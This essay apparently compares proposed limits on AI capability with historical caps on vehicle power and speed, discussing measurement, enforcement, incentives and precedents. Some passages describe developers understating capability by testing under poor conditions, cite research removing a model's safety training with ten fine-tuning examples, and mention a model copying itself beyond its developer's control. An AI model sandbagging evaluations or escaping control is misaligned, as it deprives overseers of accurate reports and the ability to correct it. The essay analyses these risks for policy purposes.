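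A law is easier to enforce against outsiders when their product has to cross a border. Ontario can stop an American truck at a weigh station, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in minutes. Governments could ban cloud companies and large businesses from running a model that exceeds the limit, which would take away much of its market. But they could not reliably stop a criminal from running it on rented or stolen computers.

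Chips are a better point of control because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised processors, and only a few companies make them. Amodei wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports while it seeks a safety agreement with China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of inspections.

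### No agreed measure

A carmaker can measure an engine's power in minutes, and a rival can repeat the test. AI developers have hundreds of tests, and the results depend on the tools, time and instructions the model gets. A developer that wants a low score can test the model under poor conditions. It could then declare less capability than the model has, as Japanese carmakers declared less power than their engines produced.

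OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a common measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), to which the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Any two developers can compute the same figure if they use the same text and divide it into tokens the same way, so perplexity is easier to check than most skills.

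Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without lowering its perplexity on ordinary text, so developers who agreed to a limit on perplexity would compete on what the limit left out, as Nissan did when it raised torque under the 280 PS ceiling. They would also need to keep the test text secret, because a model can memorise a published one.

Embedded evaluators could help with all of this because they see the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises even before the industry agrees on a measure. But the company would still control what evaluators may publish and whether they can stay, unless a law settled both.

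### Removing a limit after release

The cheapest way to limit a finished model is to train it to refuse certain requests. This limit is easy to change, like a speed limit stored in an engine control unit. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's service for customising models. The company can monitor or close that service, but nobody can cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

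Moonshot's method should be harder to undo because it removes the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material and showed no loss of unrelated skills. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

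Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology, because finding a flaw in software is close to ordinary debugging, while a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81 per cent after the removal fits this explanation, but one company's test can't establish it.

### The value of exceeding a limit

Of the conditions considered, low cost to the firm best matched whether vehicle caps held. Some limits on AI could also cost developers little. Few customers want help with a pathogen, and a developer that provided it would risk lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation. It is less clear that a limit on hacking would cost little, because security firms need models that can find flaws before criminals do. A developer can still serve those firms through a version restricted to them, much as BMW sells a higher top speed to selected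 customers.

General capability does not meet the condition at all. A model that completes more tasks correctly saves customers time and money every working day, so they have a reason to switch to a developer that exceeds the limit. That developer can also use the better model in its own research.

This second advantage undermines the incentive for rivals to keep to a cap without a contract, because a firm that breaks the cap may never end up worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer gains a lasting lead by breaking the cap. It earns 10 per period under the cap, 14 in the period when it breaks the cap, and 11 in every period after that. The developer is better off breaking the cap however much it values future earnings, because it then earns more than 10 in every period.

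It is uncertain whether a developer that broke the cap would keep its lead. If rivals needed only three months to catch up, the developer would profit only briefly, and the threat of retaliation would deter it much as it deters carmakers. If AI sped up research enough, the leader could pull further ahead each month. Amodei fears this second possibility, which is also the case in which a cap would be hardest to keep.

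Fear of disaster has the opposite effect. Suppose an uncontrolled race would leave each company with 3 a period after allowing for the risk, instead of the 8 it would get from ordinary competition. A company would then keep the cap if it valued a pound next period at 36 pence or more today (4 ÷ 11), compared with 67 pence if the alternative were ordinary competition. No vehicle cap had such a strong shared interest behind it. But the fear only favours the cap if a company believes that its own restraint would prevent the disaster. If it expects others to race anyway, it faces the risk either way and gains nothing by holding back.

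### Threats of law and penalties

AI developers worry less about legislation than the motorcycle makers did in 1999. Some of the largest developers are asking for it, as the American fleets did. The Trump administration opposes it, which removes most of the pressure on companies that don't want to be regulated. Several Democratic leaders have called for sweeping rules, so legislation could become more likely after an election or a serious incident.

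The White House accord also includes no penalty. A company that ignored it might lose official goodwill or government contracts, but no inspector can fine it. Amodei's proposed law would change this by letting the government block risky training. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every rule. That would give a company a reason to be more careful than the rules require, but only if a victim can trace the harm to its product and the company can afford to pay.

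### Where the comparison fails

Japanese drivers had no legal use for most of the 280 PS that the limit allowed. AI capability has no such saturation point in sight. A better model can do work that the previous one couldn't, so a limit that seems generous one year may rule out valuable work the next. The German 250 km/h limit also became more restrictive as engines improved, but drivers gave up only a higher top speed.

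Engineers also choose a car's power before they build it, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do after training, and users may find further skills months later. A developer can therefore exceed a capability limit by accident. To stay below the limit reliably, the developer has to stop training early or limit something it can control in advance, such as compute.

A breach of an AI limit could also be harder to reverse. When Honda sold a 300 PS saloon, regulators had years to see whether deaths rose, and could have restored the limit. A model that helps someone to start an epidemic, or that copies itself beyond its developer's control, may leave no chance to reverse the decision to allow it. A cap on cars can do some good with 80 per cent compliance because each slower car reduces some risk, but a single violation involving the most dangerous AI systems could cause the harm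 the limit was meant to prevent.

### The case for and against learning from vehicles

The vehicle cases are useful mainly as evidence of how companies behave. AI developers, like carmakers, have shareholders, rivals and a government that may regulate them. In the disputes of 2026, a market leader asked for a rule that would bind its rivals, critics accused it of protecting itself, officials encouraged cooperation without making it lawful, and customers sued. Someone who knew the history of trucks and diesel engines could have predicted much of this.

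Judging by that history, developers who accept a limit will probably compete on whatever it doesn't measure. Lobbying can also weaken a strong requirement into one that users can switch off, as happened with intelligent speed assistance. Companies could adopt a voluntary limit now on skills that customers don't want, and it would have a reasonable chance of lasting.

The case against such a limit is that it would not address the greatest danger. Limiting cars to 180 km/h did almost nothing to reduce ordinary speeding, and removing cyberattack material does little to reduce the danger from a model's general capability. The vehicle record also contains no example of rivals giving up something that met three conditions at once: customers badly wanted it, the first rival to break the agreement would have gained a lasting lead, and outsiders could copy it within months.

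Other limits may be closer precedents for AI than those on cars and trucks. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar the next year set conditions for resuming them. The biologists had scientific competitors but few commercial ones. Under some arms control agreements, hostile states have accepted inspections by each other. A limit on the pace of AI would need such inspections, which no carmakers' agreement ever had.
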